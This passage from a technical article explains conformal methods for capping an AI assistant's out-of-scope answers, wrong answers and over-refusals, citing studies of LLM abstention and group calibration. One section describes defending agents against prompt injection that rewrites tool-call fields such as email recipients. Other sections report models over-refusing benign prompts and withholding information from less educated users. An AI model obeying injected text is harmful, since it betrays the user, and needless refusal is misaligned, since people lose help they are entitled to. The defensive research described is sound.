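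| Quantity | Averaged over | Can refusing more requests raise it? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | Out-of-scope requests | No | Conformal threshold |
| Expected loss | All requests | No, if refusals cost nothing | Conformal risk control |
| Selective risk | Answered requests | Yes | Learn then Test |

*Conformal risk control*, the method in the 2022 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends the counting argument to losses of any size. Let $L_i(t)$ be the loss on calibration request $i$ with threshold $t$, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The company starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it for as long as

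$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The formula sets a cautious threshold by assuming that the next request will cause the largest possible loss. The proof compares this threshold with the one the company would choose if it knew the next request's true loss. The second threshold doesn't depend on the order of the $n+1$ requests, and the next request is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most $\alpha$. The cautious threshold is at least as strict, and a stricter threshold never raises the loss, so the expected loss there is also at most $\alpha$.

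Among 199 out-of-scope requests, the condition allows nine leaks, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. The threshold is again the tenth-lowest score, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that the two methods coincide for losses of 0 and 1. Larger losses need more data. If a wrong answer counts as 10, as in the invented costs, $B/(n+1)$ alone exceeds a cap of 0.1 per request when there are fewer than 99 calibration requests.

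This guarantee also holds only on average. In one experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a model marked polyps in medical images, with a 10% cap on the share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have been above 10%.

The last step of the proof fails if refusing more can raise the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum despite the cap. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the total cost from the section on costs, where each refused customer counts 4, because that cost first falls and then rises as the gate gets stricter.

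One proposed repair is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This works badly here because the strictest gate refuses every customer, so the repaired loss is at least 4 for every in-scope request at every threshold. With 4% of requests out of scope, the repaired average can't fall below 3.84 per request, although the average loss with no gate is only 0.04 when all billing answers are right. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof needs only a form of stability, meaning roughly that a threshold chosen without a request does about as well on that request as one chosen with it. Losses that rise and fall as the threshold changes can meet this condition, but the company has to establish the stability separately.

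### Why selective risk needs another method

As the earlier list of ten requests showed, a stricter threshold can raise selective risk because it may remove only correct answers. The threshold changes the number of answers as well as the number of errors, so the argument for conformal risk control doesn't apply.

Learn then Test tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the selective risk is above the target. The company counts the errors among the calibration requests the assistant would answer at that threshold, then calculates the probability of seeing that few or fewer if the true risk were exactly at the target. If that probability is small enough, the company accepts the threshold.

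For a 5% target error rate and 95% confidence, a single threshold passes with no errors in 59 answers, one in 93 or two in 124. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The company can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by the number of thresholds, but that makes every test much harder to pass. Alternatively, it can use *fixed-sequence testing*, in which it fixes an order before it sees the results, usually from strict to loose, and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

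Here is an invented run:

| Threshold | Calibration requests answered | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true risk of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 0.6% | Pass |
| 0.10 | 200 | 4 | 2.6% | Pass |
| 0.20 | 300 | 11 | 18% | Fail, stop |

The company uses 0.10. It can't try 0.30, even if that threshold would pass. It also shouldn't start with a threshold so strict that the assistant answers fewer than 59 calibration requests, because that threshold would fail even without errors and end the run.

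Unlike basic conformal risk control, this method gives 95% confidence that the selective risk of the company's own threshold is within the target. It requires independent calibration requests, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

### Gemini Pro in 2024

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) used conformal prediction to decide when a language model should abstain. They knew of no earlier work that did this. They had Gemini Pro answer each question once with its most likely wording and ten more times with random sampling. The model then estimated how many of the ten agreed with the first answer and abstained if the number was too low. They set the cutoff using conformal risk control, to cap wrong answers as a share of all questions.

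On 4,000 questions about people's schedules, with a 10% cap and 3,200 calibration questions, the model gave wrong answers to 8.2% of test questions and abstained on 12%. With a score based on the probability of the answer's words, the error rate was similar, but the model abstained on 22%. These answers were often long, which makes word probabilities a poor guide. On trivia questions with short answers, the two kinds of score did about equally well.

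The results for small calibration sets look erratic, but rounding explains much of the pattern:

| Calibration questions | Errors the rule allows among them | Wrong answers in the test | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 15 | 0 | 4.0% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 8.8% | 12% |
| 25 | 1 | 4.5% | 31% |

Getting through 15 questions without an error is harder than getting through 10, so the larger set gives a stricter cutoff. Each figure is rough because it averages only ten random draws. A company with little data should choose a set size at which $a(n+1)$ is a whole number. For a 5% cap, 39 out-of-scope requests allow an average leakage rate of 5%, while 38 allow only 2.6%.

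The cap also applies only to the measured error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used Gemini itself to judge whether answers to the schedule questions matched the correct ones, and they calculate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher. The true rate in the main result could therefore be as high as 13%, despite the 10% cap.

### Methods from 2026

In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) avoid repeated sampling. They trained models to solve mathematics problems within a fixed token limit, then froze them and scored each answer by the average surprise of the least expected tenth of its tokens. They used this score with conformal risk control to cap wrong submissions at 6.5% of all problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard problems, wrong submissions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens fell from 30.3% to 5.8%.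 On another set, DAPO, the rate was 7.1%, slightly above the target. This is compatible with the guarantee, since the cap holds on average and the test had only 500 problems.

Chen and Li state that their cap differs from a cap on errors among submitted answers, and the difference can be large. The model submitted right answers to 16.6% of the Omni-MATH problems and wrong ones to 5.8%, so about 26% of its submissions were wrong. On DAPO, 17% of submissions were wrong. Users see only the submissions, so they would be unlikely to call this assistant 94% reliable. The cutoff also removed many right answers. By the published figures, about 29% of the Omni-MATH problems had a right answer before calibration, compared with 16.6% after.

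Selective risk is the target in Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They sampled ten answers per question, measured how much their meanings differed, and looked for the loosest cutoff at which an upper confidence bound on the error rate stayed within the target. They tested seven fairly old models on two question sets, with 100 random splits for each. These are some of the results on trivia questions with the tighter of their two bounds:

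| Model | Error rate with no abstention | 5% target: splits with a usable cutoff | 5% target: answered | 5% target: errors among answers | 10% target: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.5% | 100 of 100 | 72% | 4.2% | 94% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 11.6% | 100 of 100 | 57% | 3.7% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 12.5% | 96 of 100 | 39% | 3.7% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 16.3% | 66 of 100 | 24% | 3.8% | 52% |
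| Vicuna (7B) | 16.9% | 1 of 100 | 30% | 5.7% | 57% |

The choice of bound mattered a great deal at 5%. With the looser bound, six of the seven models had no usable cutoff in any of the 100 splits.

The one split that produced a cutoff for the smaller Vicuna model had an error rate above the target. On the other question set, the method found a cutoff for the larger Vicuna model in 14 splits, with an average error rate of 5.5%. Error rates above the target can occur even when such a method is valid, because the guarantee counts a split with no cutoff as a success. When most splits have no cutoff, the few that do may be mostly ones that passed by chance. A company that tries many gates or calibration sets until one passes has the same problem.

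The theorem also doesn't cover the procedure used in the experiments. It applies to a list of cutoffs fixed in advance, with the permitted chance of failure divided among them. Dong and Shinnou instead tried every observed score as a cutoff and did not divide the permitted chance of failure. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last cutoff that passes. The measured error rates are still mostly below the targets, which is encouraging.

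Kotte fixed 200 cutoffs in advance, stopped testing at the first failure, and certified only 51 to 80 of 716 configurations. Over five random splits, only 1 of 261 certificates from the loosest bound and 1 of 409 from the tightest failed on the test data, although the method permits up to 10% to fail. Cutoffs chosen by rules of thumb missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. Kotte could certify 16% of the configurations for extracting names and 8% of those for answering questions after relaxing the target to allow an error rate of up to 30%, which few companies would accept from a billing assistant.

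Comparing the two studies also shows that the meaning of a 10% error target depends heavily on what counts as an error. Both used TriviaQA questions, and three Qwen2.5 models appear in both. Kotte required an exact match and found an average error rate of 44% across five models. Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer similar enough to the reference, and their seven models had error rates of 9% to 17%. The true rates are probably in between, since exact matching rejects correct paraphrases and similarity matching can accept wrong answers.

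Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start by setting a minimum for coverage, the share of requests the assistant answers. If the company wants to answer at least 80% of requests, it ranks the calibration requests by uncertainty and sets the cutoff near the 80th percentile. This uses the same rank argument as the cap on over-refusal and needs no labels. But it counts all requests equally, so an assistant could meet the minimum by answering requests for essays and refusing customers' questions.

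They then derive a lower bound on the share of answers that are correct, treating the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions and an accuracy of 50%, that figure is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so the bound is an estimate, not a strict finite-sample guarantee. Their uncertainty score, which tracks how strongly the model's stored knowledge changes its internal representations, did better than eight alternatives on six datasets. On average, 75% of the answers were correct.

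All four of these 2026 studies control wrong answers. Like the 2024 paper, none measures how many out-of-scope requests a restricted assistant answers. The same mathematics applies directly to scope, as the derivation with 199 requests shows, but there is little evidence about how many customers a real assistant would turn away under a leakage cap of 1% or 5%.

A billing company could use both kinds of cap, with one score for scope and another for correctness. It would calibrate the first on out-of-scope requests and the second on in-scope ones, and the assistant would answer only if both scores passed their thresholds. Unlike caps on leakage and over-refusal, these two can't conflict, because an extra refusal never adds a leak or a wrong answer. But over-refusals can add up. If the scope check refused 6% of customers and the correctness check refused 10%, the assistant could turn away as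 many as 16%, and neither cap would limit the total. Both caps also apply to average rates, so they can hold overall while one group of customers or one kind of request does much worse, and both depend on future requests resembling the calibration set.

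## What a guarantee on the average leaves out

An assistant can meet a 5% cap on leakage and still answer every legal question it receives. In the invented billing example, 400 of every 10,000 requests are out of scope. Suppose 20 of those 400, or 5%, are legal questions. If the assistant answers all 20 and refuses the other 380, its leakage rate is exactly 5%.

The conformal procedure can easily produce something close to this. A question such as "Can you legally charge me this fee?" shares most of its words with ordinary billing questions, so the gate may well give it a low refusal score. Suppose ten of the 199 calibration requests are legal questions, and they have the ten lowest scores. The threshold is then the highest of those ten scores, and a new legal question has a 10 in 11 chance of falling below it.

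If a topic makes up a share $q$ of out-of-scope requests, a cap of $a$ on the average leakage rate allows a rate of up to $a/q$ on that topic. Under a 5% cap, the leakage rate on a topic with a 20% share could reach 25%.

### Averages, groups and single requests

A *marginal* guarantee covers only the average over all out-of-scope requests. A *group-conditional* guarantee applies the cap separately within each group that the company has named, such as legal questions. A *fully conditional* guarantee applies it to every individual request:

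$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{marginal:}\quad & P(\text{answered} \mid \text{out of scope}) \le a\\
\text{group-conditional:}\quad & P(\text{answered} \mid \text{out of scope, group } g) \le a \ \text{ for every named } g\\
\text{fully conditional:}\quad & P(\text{answered} \mid \text{request } x) \le a \ \text{ for every out-of-scope } x
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last line the request is fixed, so the probability comes from the draw of the calibration set.

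*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. A study of heart-disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), found a milder version of this problem. A 90% guarantee held on average, but the predictions included the truth for 99% of people aged 18 to 39 and only 82% of those aged 60 and over, the group at highest risk.

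### Why no useful gate can guarantee every request

A fully conditional guarantee would suit the company best, but without assumptions about the data, only a useless gate can have one. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved this for methods that return a set of possible labels. If such a method includes the right label with 95% probability at every input, then at almost every input that has no chance of recurring, it must include *each* possible label at least 95% of the time. A gate with a 5% cap would therefore have to refuse almost every new request, including plain billing questions, at least 95% of the time.

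Suppose a customer asks about a £3.12 adjustment on line 9 of a bill, in words nobody has used before. Now imagine a second company that receives the same requests with the same labels, except that this question is out of scope. Its calibration set would almost certainly be identical, so its gate would treat the question the same way. A guarantee without assumptions has to hold for both companies, so the gate can answer the question at most 5% of the time, even at the company where the question is in scope. The same argument applies to any other new question.

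Typed requests sometimes recur, and Vovk's theorem makes an exception for inputs with a positive probability. That exception helps only with common requests. If a question makes up one in a million requests and the company has labelled 10,000, there is at most a 1% chance that the question is among them, so the gate could answer it at most 6% of the time. "When is my bill due?" might appear hundreds of times among the labelled requests, in which case the company can look up the label. Vovk (2024), in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness*, attributes the difficulty to objects so complex, such as videos, that we are unlikely to see two identical ones.

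A company could get around the theorem by assuming that similar requests have the same label. This is often true, but a user who disguises a request for a history essay as a billing query is trying to make it resemble requests that have a different label.

A weaker goal is to cap leakage at 5% within every conceivable subgroup that makes up at least 10% of out-of-scope requests, but even this requires the company to cut overall leakage to 0.5%. One such subgroup consists of all the leaked requests, plus enough refused ones to bring it up to 10%. If the overall leakage rate is 5%, half of that subgroup leaks. Barber and colleagues prove a similar result for predicted ranges of numbers, where essentially no method does better than tightening the average guarantee in this way. Later researchers have mostly pursued weaker goals or added assumptions, and *Conditional predictive inference with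 $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several of these attempts.

### Calibration by group

The company can give guarantees for a limited number of groups named in advance. It sorts its out-of-scope calibration requests by group and computes a separate threshold for each group, using the same counting argument as before.

Vovk tested this on a spam filter with 999 calibration messages and a 5% limit on errors. With one pooled calibration, the method made errors on 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight runs. Calibrating separately for genuine email and spam brought both rates to just over 5%. This raised the error rate for genuine email, although Vovk considers losing a genuine email much more harmful than letting spam through. A company that calibrates by group should choose a limit for each group rather than apply the average limit to all of them.

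The main price is data, because the minimum of 99 out-of-scope examples for a 1% cap now applies to every topic:

| 1% cap on leakage | Fewest examples per topic | Fewest in total |
|---|---|---|
| On the average over all topics | no minimum | 99 |
| On each of 20 topics | 99 | 1,980 |
| On each of 20 topics, with 95% confidence that all 20 caps hold | 597 | 11,940 |

The last row divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the topics. The totals understate the work of finding the examples. If the invented company's 20 topics are equally common, each makes up 0.2% of all requests, so labellers would have to read about 49,500 random requests to find 99 legal questions. Searching the logs for words like "lawyer" would be faster, but it would miss the legal questions that leak, which are the ones that sound most like billing. Vovk suggests having at least about 100 examples in a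 typical group.

The gate also has to choose a threshold for each request. It can usually detect the language, but it has to estimate the topic, and if it misclassifies a legal question as a request about a rival's tariff, it applies the wrong threshold. The company can avoid relying on this classification by using the lowest of the 20 thresholds for every request. All 20 caps then hold, but the hardest topic determines how many customers the assistant refuses.

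Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, compared a single refusal threshold with separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. They set a 10% limit on errors among the science questions that small open models answered rather than refused. When hard questions rose from a third of the set to half, the single threshold broke the limit in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama 3.1 (8B). The separate thresholds never broke it with either model. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have guaranteed this result. When they used another model's score instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials across three models, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

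Salem and colleagues then required the limit to hold for every group. Small groups used a broader group's threshold. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Few companies would accept an assistant that declines about half of customers' requests, so it makes sense to give separate guarantees only to the groups that need them.

### Which groups matter

For leakage, the obvious groups are topics, because a leaked poem and leaked legal advice do very different amounts of harm. For over-refusal, language and customer type matter more. Suppose that 384 of the invented company's 9,600 in-scope requests are in Polish, and that the gate refuses half of those but only 96 of the other 9,216. The over-refusal rate is still 3% (288 of 9,600).

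When refusals are spread randomly across questions, a customer who is refused can rephrase and will probably get an answer. If the gate handles Polish poorly, a Polish speaker who rephrases in Polish may be refused again, and may find an English phone line difficult to use. Refusals can also cluster on an in-scope topic. If the gate refuses most questions from people who can't pay, the average refusal rate hardly changes, but the customers who most need an answer don't get one.

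Published evidence on languages mostly concerns safety refusals, and it doesn't point in one direction:

- On African languages, according to *AfriGuard* (2026), specialised guard models did worse than general language models, through both over-refusal and missed harm.
- When users asked models to rewrite hate speech without the hate, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found substantially more false refusals in Spanish, and consistently few in Chinese.
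- GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, in tests by *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Gemini refused none in either language.
- In *PowerBench* (2026), 22 models refused Chinese requests about as often as the average for eight languages.

A company therefore can't assume that its gate is harshest on the less common languages. Refusals may also vary with who the user is or whom the prompt mentions. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and that Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3.1 (8B) refused 16% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. These are older models, and none of the studies tested a scope gate.

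Capping over-refusal for one language takes much less data than capping leakage for one topic. About 2,600 random requests would include the 99 Polish billing questions needed for a 1% cap. But if the gate can't distinguish Polish billing questions from Polish requests for essays, a threshold that lets the billing questions through will also let the essay requests through. The company then needs a better gate or Polish-speaking staff.

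### Separate thresholds for the parts of a tool call

The most detailed test of group thresholds in AI systems involves software agents. An agent acts through *tool calls*, structured commands with named fields such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from a web page may properly influence the body, but it should never set the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts fields into roles, including "target" (where an action goes), "credential" and "content", and gives each role its own threshold and its own cap on violations. A violation is a field that an attacker's text changed and the system let through.

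One pooled threshold failed because the dangerous target fields are rare. They made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% cap on the average violation rate could allow violations in about 8% of them. The average doesn't show whether violations are in email bodies or in recipients. Guaranteeing a 1% cap on target fields would require holding the average to 0.12%. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, pooled control kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target field.

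Rahman and colleagues also tested the thresholds on tools not used in calibration. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with four tool suites (banking, office work, Slack and travel), and calibrated on three suites and tested on the fourth. Holding out each suite in turn for six models gave 24 conditions, each with a 2% limit on target violations.

| Thresholds | Conditions within the limit | Worst violation rate | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
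|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, conformal | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| By role, fixed without conformal calibration | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| By role, conformal | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

Some of the gap may come from the set-up, which gave pooled methods a budget of 10% over all fields. But in another test, the researchers gave four pooled methods a 1% limit on targets, and each exceeded it with at least one model, by up to 20 percentage points. Thresholds by role kept the rate at or below 0.3%. The 24 successes are observed results that no guarantee covers, because new tools aren't exchangeable with old ones. In eight other tests with changed models or attacks, fixed thresholds by role did as well as conformal ones, so most of the benefit there came from separating the roles.

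Agents finished far fewer tasks as a result. When the system rejected every flagged call, they finished 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 27.4% under pooled control and 35.1% with no defence. When the system instead put trusted values back into the flagged fields, they finished 25.2%, compared with 35.0% under pooled control. These figures come from recorded runs in which the agents couldn't try another approach after a block, so a live agent might do better.

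Capping the violation rate for credentials at 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 credential fields, but each calibration set had at most 22. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. They observed no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the pool's average, so the rate for credentials, one of the most dangerous roles, could still exceed the cap. A billing company with few examples of requests for other customers' data would have the same problem.

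### A conformal gate in front of a deny list

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, whose audit of hand-written denials appeared earlier, also combined a conformal gate with a fixed deny list. A trained model scores each request for access, and the gate caps the share of forbidden requests it grants. The deny list then blocks any request it names, even if the gate granted it.

On a test policy that the researchers wrote themselves, the list covered about 96% of forbidden requests. With a 5% cap, the gate met its target but granted 4.6% of the listed requests, and with a 0.5% cap it granted 0.4%. With the list in place, the system granted none of these requests.

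The list does nothing about forbidden requests that it doesn't name. The paper reports that the gate grants 39% of these at the 5% cap, but that would put the overall rate near 6%, not the reported 4.7%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Still, one would expect a higher-than-average rate in a small group that contains most of the difficult cases.

On two policies derived from real organisations, the trained model combined with mined rules granted many listed requests. A deny list that had passed the audit's check stopped them all without withholding any legitimate access. The conformal gate with a 1% cap withheld 70% of legitimate access under one policy and 22% under the other. For requests that a company can name exactly, a checked list is safer than a very strict threshold and withholds less legitimate access.

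### When to add a hard rule

A 1% cap limits how common leaking requests are in ordinary traffic, not the chance that a particular forbidden request gets through. If the gate is a fixed classifier, the same words always get the same score, so "Read me the card number on my neighbour's account" either leaks every time or never does. Even in ordinary traffic, the invented company would have four leaks in every 10,000 requests, which is acceptable for poems but not for card numbers. A user who can try many wordings in one conversation also has many chances to find one that leaks.

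A hard rule makes sense when a single leak would be unacceptable and the system can check the condition exactly. For card numbers, the best place for the rule is probably the database, which can be limited to returning records for the account the customer has logged in to. The rule then holds however the customer words the request and whatever the gate decides. But it depends on reliable inputs. When Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati removed attributes from requests, their deny list missed 60% of the requests it should have stopped. The database rule would also fail if the login system identified the wrong customer.

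"Never give legal advice" is much harder to turn into a hard rule, because no database field identifies legal questions. A filter for the word "sue" would miss "Can I take you to court?" and block messages containing the name Sue. The company is better off setting a separate threshold for legal questions, if it can find enough examples, and having staff handle the doubtful ones.

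## When the requests change

The thresholds and caps described so far assume that new requests resemble the labelled ones. This can stop being true in at least three ways. Out-of-scope requests can become more or less common, new kinds of request can appear, or the company can redefine the scope, so that the same request gets a different label. Each does different damage:

| Change | Cap on the leakage rate | Threshold on a probability | Target for selective risk |
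|---|---|---|---|
| More out-of-scope requests of the same kinds | Still holds | Too high | Can fail |
| New kinds of request | Can fail | Can be wrong in either direction | Can fail |
| A new definition of scope | Void until someone relabels the data | Wrong for the affected requests | Void until someone relabels the data |

### More out-of-scope requests

Suppose the invented company moves its assistant from the billing page to its home page, and the share of out-of-scope requests rises from 4% to 40%. Assume that the mix of billing questions stays the same, and so does the mix of out-of-scope requests, such as those for essays or rival tariffs.

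The conformal cap on leakage still holds because the company computed it from out-of-scope requests alone. However, a 5% cap now allows 200 leaks in every 10,000 requests, up from 20.

A probability threshold stops working when the overall share of out-of-scope requests changes. The odds that any given request is out of scope are proportional to the overall odds, which rise from 1/24 to 2/3, a factor of 16. A request that had a 20% chance of being out of scope now has an 80% chance. If the gate still produces the old scores, the company should lower its threshold from 0.8 to 0.2. With the five invented groups from the section on costs, keeping the old threshold costs 1,250 per 10,000 requests. Refusing group 3 as well, which was a mistake at the old share, lowers the cost to 850.

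The effect on selective risk is larger. If the model gets 10% of billing questions wrong, the average loss with no refusals rises from 0.136 to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46. By the formula for the minimum refusal rate, the assistant must now refuse at least 0.41/0.95, or 43%, of all requests to meet a 5% target, up from 9.1%. Most of those refusals are welcome, since 40% of the requests are out of scope, but a company that monitors only its refusal rate might think the gate had broken.

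The assumption about the mixture matters. If the rise comes from a popular post about getting free homework help from the assistant, most of the newcomers will want essays, and the overall leakage rate will move towards the gate's rate on essays, which could be well above or below 5%.

### New kinds of request and a new scope

A cap computed from old requests doesn't limit leakage on new kinds of requests. Suppose the gate has a leakage rate of 5%, and a new kind of request then makes up a fifth of out-of-scope traffic. If the gate answers all of these, the leakage rate rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%. The gate may also refuse many new in-scope questions, such as complaints about a price rise.

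A change of scope is easier to handle, because the company knows when it happened and still has the old requests. Suppose 30 of the 199 out-of-scope calibration requests concern mobile plans, and the company decides to support them. It can move those 30 to the in-scope file and recompute the threshold from the other 169. For a 5% cap, $k$ is 0.05 × 170 rounded down to 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score.

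Relabelling restores the leakage cap but doesn't change the gate. A classifier trained to treat mobile questions as out of scope will still give them high scores, so the assistant will refuse new customers' questions. If the gate reads the scope from a prompt, the company can edit the prompt, but it then has to rescore the calibration requests. Selling mobile plans will also bring in more questions about them, so the mixture of requests will change along with the labels.

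### Reweighting old requests

If the company knows how the mixture has changed, it can make the old requests stand in for the new ones by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out how to do this without losing the conformal guarantee. Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio, meaning how many times more common a request like $x$ is now than it was in the calibration data. When a new request $x$ arrives, calibration request $i$ gets the weight

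$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{w(x_1) + \dots + w(x_n) + w(x)},$$

and the new request gets $w(x)$ over the same total. For a leakage cap of $a$, the company uses the highest calibration score for which the weights of the calibration requests below it, plus the weight of the new request, add up to at most $a$. With equal weights, this is the counting rule from before.

Suppose 20 of the 199 out-of-scope calibration requests ask about a rival's tariff, and these include the ten lowest-scoring requests. A price war then doubles the share of such questions from 10% to 20% of out-of-scope traffic. The old threshold, the tenth-lowest score, lets through about half of the rival questions, so the leakage rate rises to about 10%. The reweighted calculation counts each rival question as 2 and every other request as 0.89. Including a new rival question, the total is about 201, and 5% of that is about 10. Subtracting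 2 for the new question leaves 8, which allows four rival questions below the threshold. The company therefore uses the fifth-lowest score, and the leakage rate returns to about 5%.

The method assumes that the same request gets the same label as before, so it doesn't help when the scope is redefined. It also assumes that the company knows the density ratio or can estimate it well. The company can estimate the ratio without new labels by training a classifier to distinguish old requests from new ones, then weighting each old request by the classifier's odds that it is new. Any constant factor in the weights cancels out. With text, though, the classifier might rely on words like "April" that reveal the date but have little to do with the kind of request, which would give a few requests enormous weights.

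Large weights make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues quote, gives its effective size as

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

After reweighting, the 199 requests in the example above have an effective sample size of about 179. If only two of them had been about a rival's tariff, and such questions had risen to 20% of out-of-scope traffic, the effective sample size would be about 43. A new rival question would then carry 9% of the total weight, more than the 5% cap, so the assistant would have to refuse it whatever its score. If none of the 199 had been about a rival's tariff, there would be no such requests to reweight.

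Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for predicted ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. The ordinary method's ranges did so 90.2% of the time when nothing had changed and 82.2% of the time on a deliberately shifted test set. Reweighting raised the second figure to 90.8%, but the test used the true weights, which a company wouldn't have. The results also varied more from trial to trial than they did without a shift, as one would expect from a smaller effective sample.

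*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* applies the same idea when class shares change. In the invented example, where the out-of-scope share rises from 4% to 40%, each out-of-scope request in a random sample would count as 10 and each in-scope request as 0.625. The company could use these weights to estimate its new selective risk from old labels if it knew the new share.

### Bounds that grow with the shift

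Suppose the company doesn't know how the mixture has changed but thinks the change is small. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. "This request scores below the threshold" is an event, so if the distance between old and new out-of-scope requests is $d$, the leakage rate at a fixed threshold can't rise by more than $d$. When a new kind of request makes up a fifth of out-of-scope traffic, $d$ is 0.2 and a 5% cap on leakage rises to 25%, close to the 24% in the worst case above.

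Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, prove a more flexible version that lets the company give less weight to old requests. It chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration request before seeing the data. Translated to leakage, the bound is

$$P(\text{leak}) \le a + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + 1}\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the data in their original order and the data with request $i$ and the new request swapped. If the data are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the original cap returns.

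Suppose the company has 400 old out-of-scope requests with a distance of 0.2 and 199 recent ones with a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the bound adds 14 percentage points to a 5% cap. If the old requests count a tenth as much as the recent ones, it adds 5 points. This is a good reason to favour recent data, but the company can't calculate its own guarantee because it doesn't know the distances. Estimating them for free text is about as hard as estimating density ratios.

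### Adjusting the threshold as requests arrive

Another approach is to let the gate react to its own mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target fixed but let the level that sets the threshold move. For a leakage cap of $a$, let $a_t$ be the working cap when out-of-scope request $t$ arrives, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if that request leaks and 0 if the assistant refuses it. The update is

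$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(a - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.02, each refusal raises the working cap by 0.001 and each leak lowers it by 0.019. Here is an invented run with the 199 calibration requests:

| Out-of-scope request | Working cap | Threshold | Outcome | New working cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 10th-lowest score | Refused | 0.051 |
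| 2 | 0.051 | 10th-lowest score | Refused | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 10th-lowest score | Leaked | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 6th-lowest score | Refused | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 6th-lowest score | Leaked | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 3rd-lowest score | Leaked | −0.004 |
| 7 | −0.004 | Refuse everything | Refused | −0.003 |

After the third leak, the assistant refuses everything until nine more out-of-scope requests have arrived. If 4% of requests are out of scope, an invented figure, it turns away about 216 customers with in-scope requests in the meantime.

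Gibbs and Candès prove that over $T$ rounds the average error differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(a_1,\, 1-a_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma},$$

with no assumptions about the data. In the example this is 48.5/$T$, or about 5 percentage points after 1,000 out-of-scope requests. Most of that allowance is for leaking too little. Their proof also implies a much tighter limit on leaking too much. The working cap never falls below $-\gamma$, so the number of leaks can exceed 5% of $T$ by at most (0.05 + 0.02)/0.02, or 3.5. Among 1,000 out-of-scope requests, there can be at most 53 leaks, however the requests change.

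This is a strong result, but the table shows that when the scores stop being informative, the method keeps leaks down by refusing everyone. A smaller step makes the threshold steadier but slower to react. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, up to 11 extra leaks could get through.

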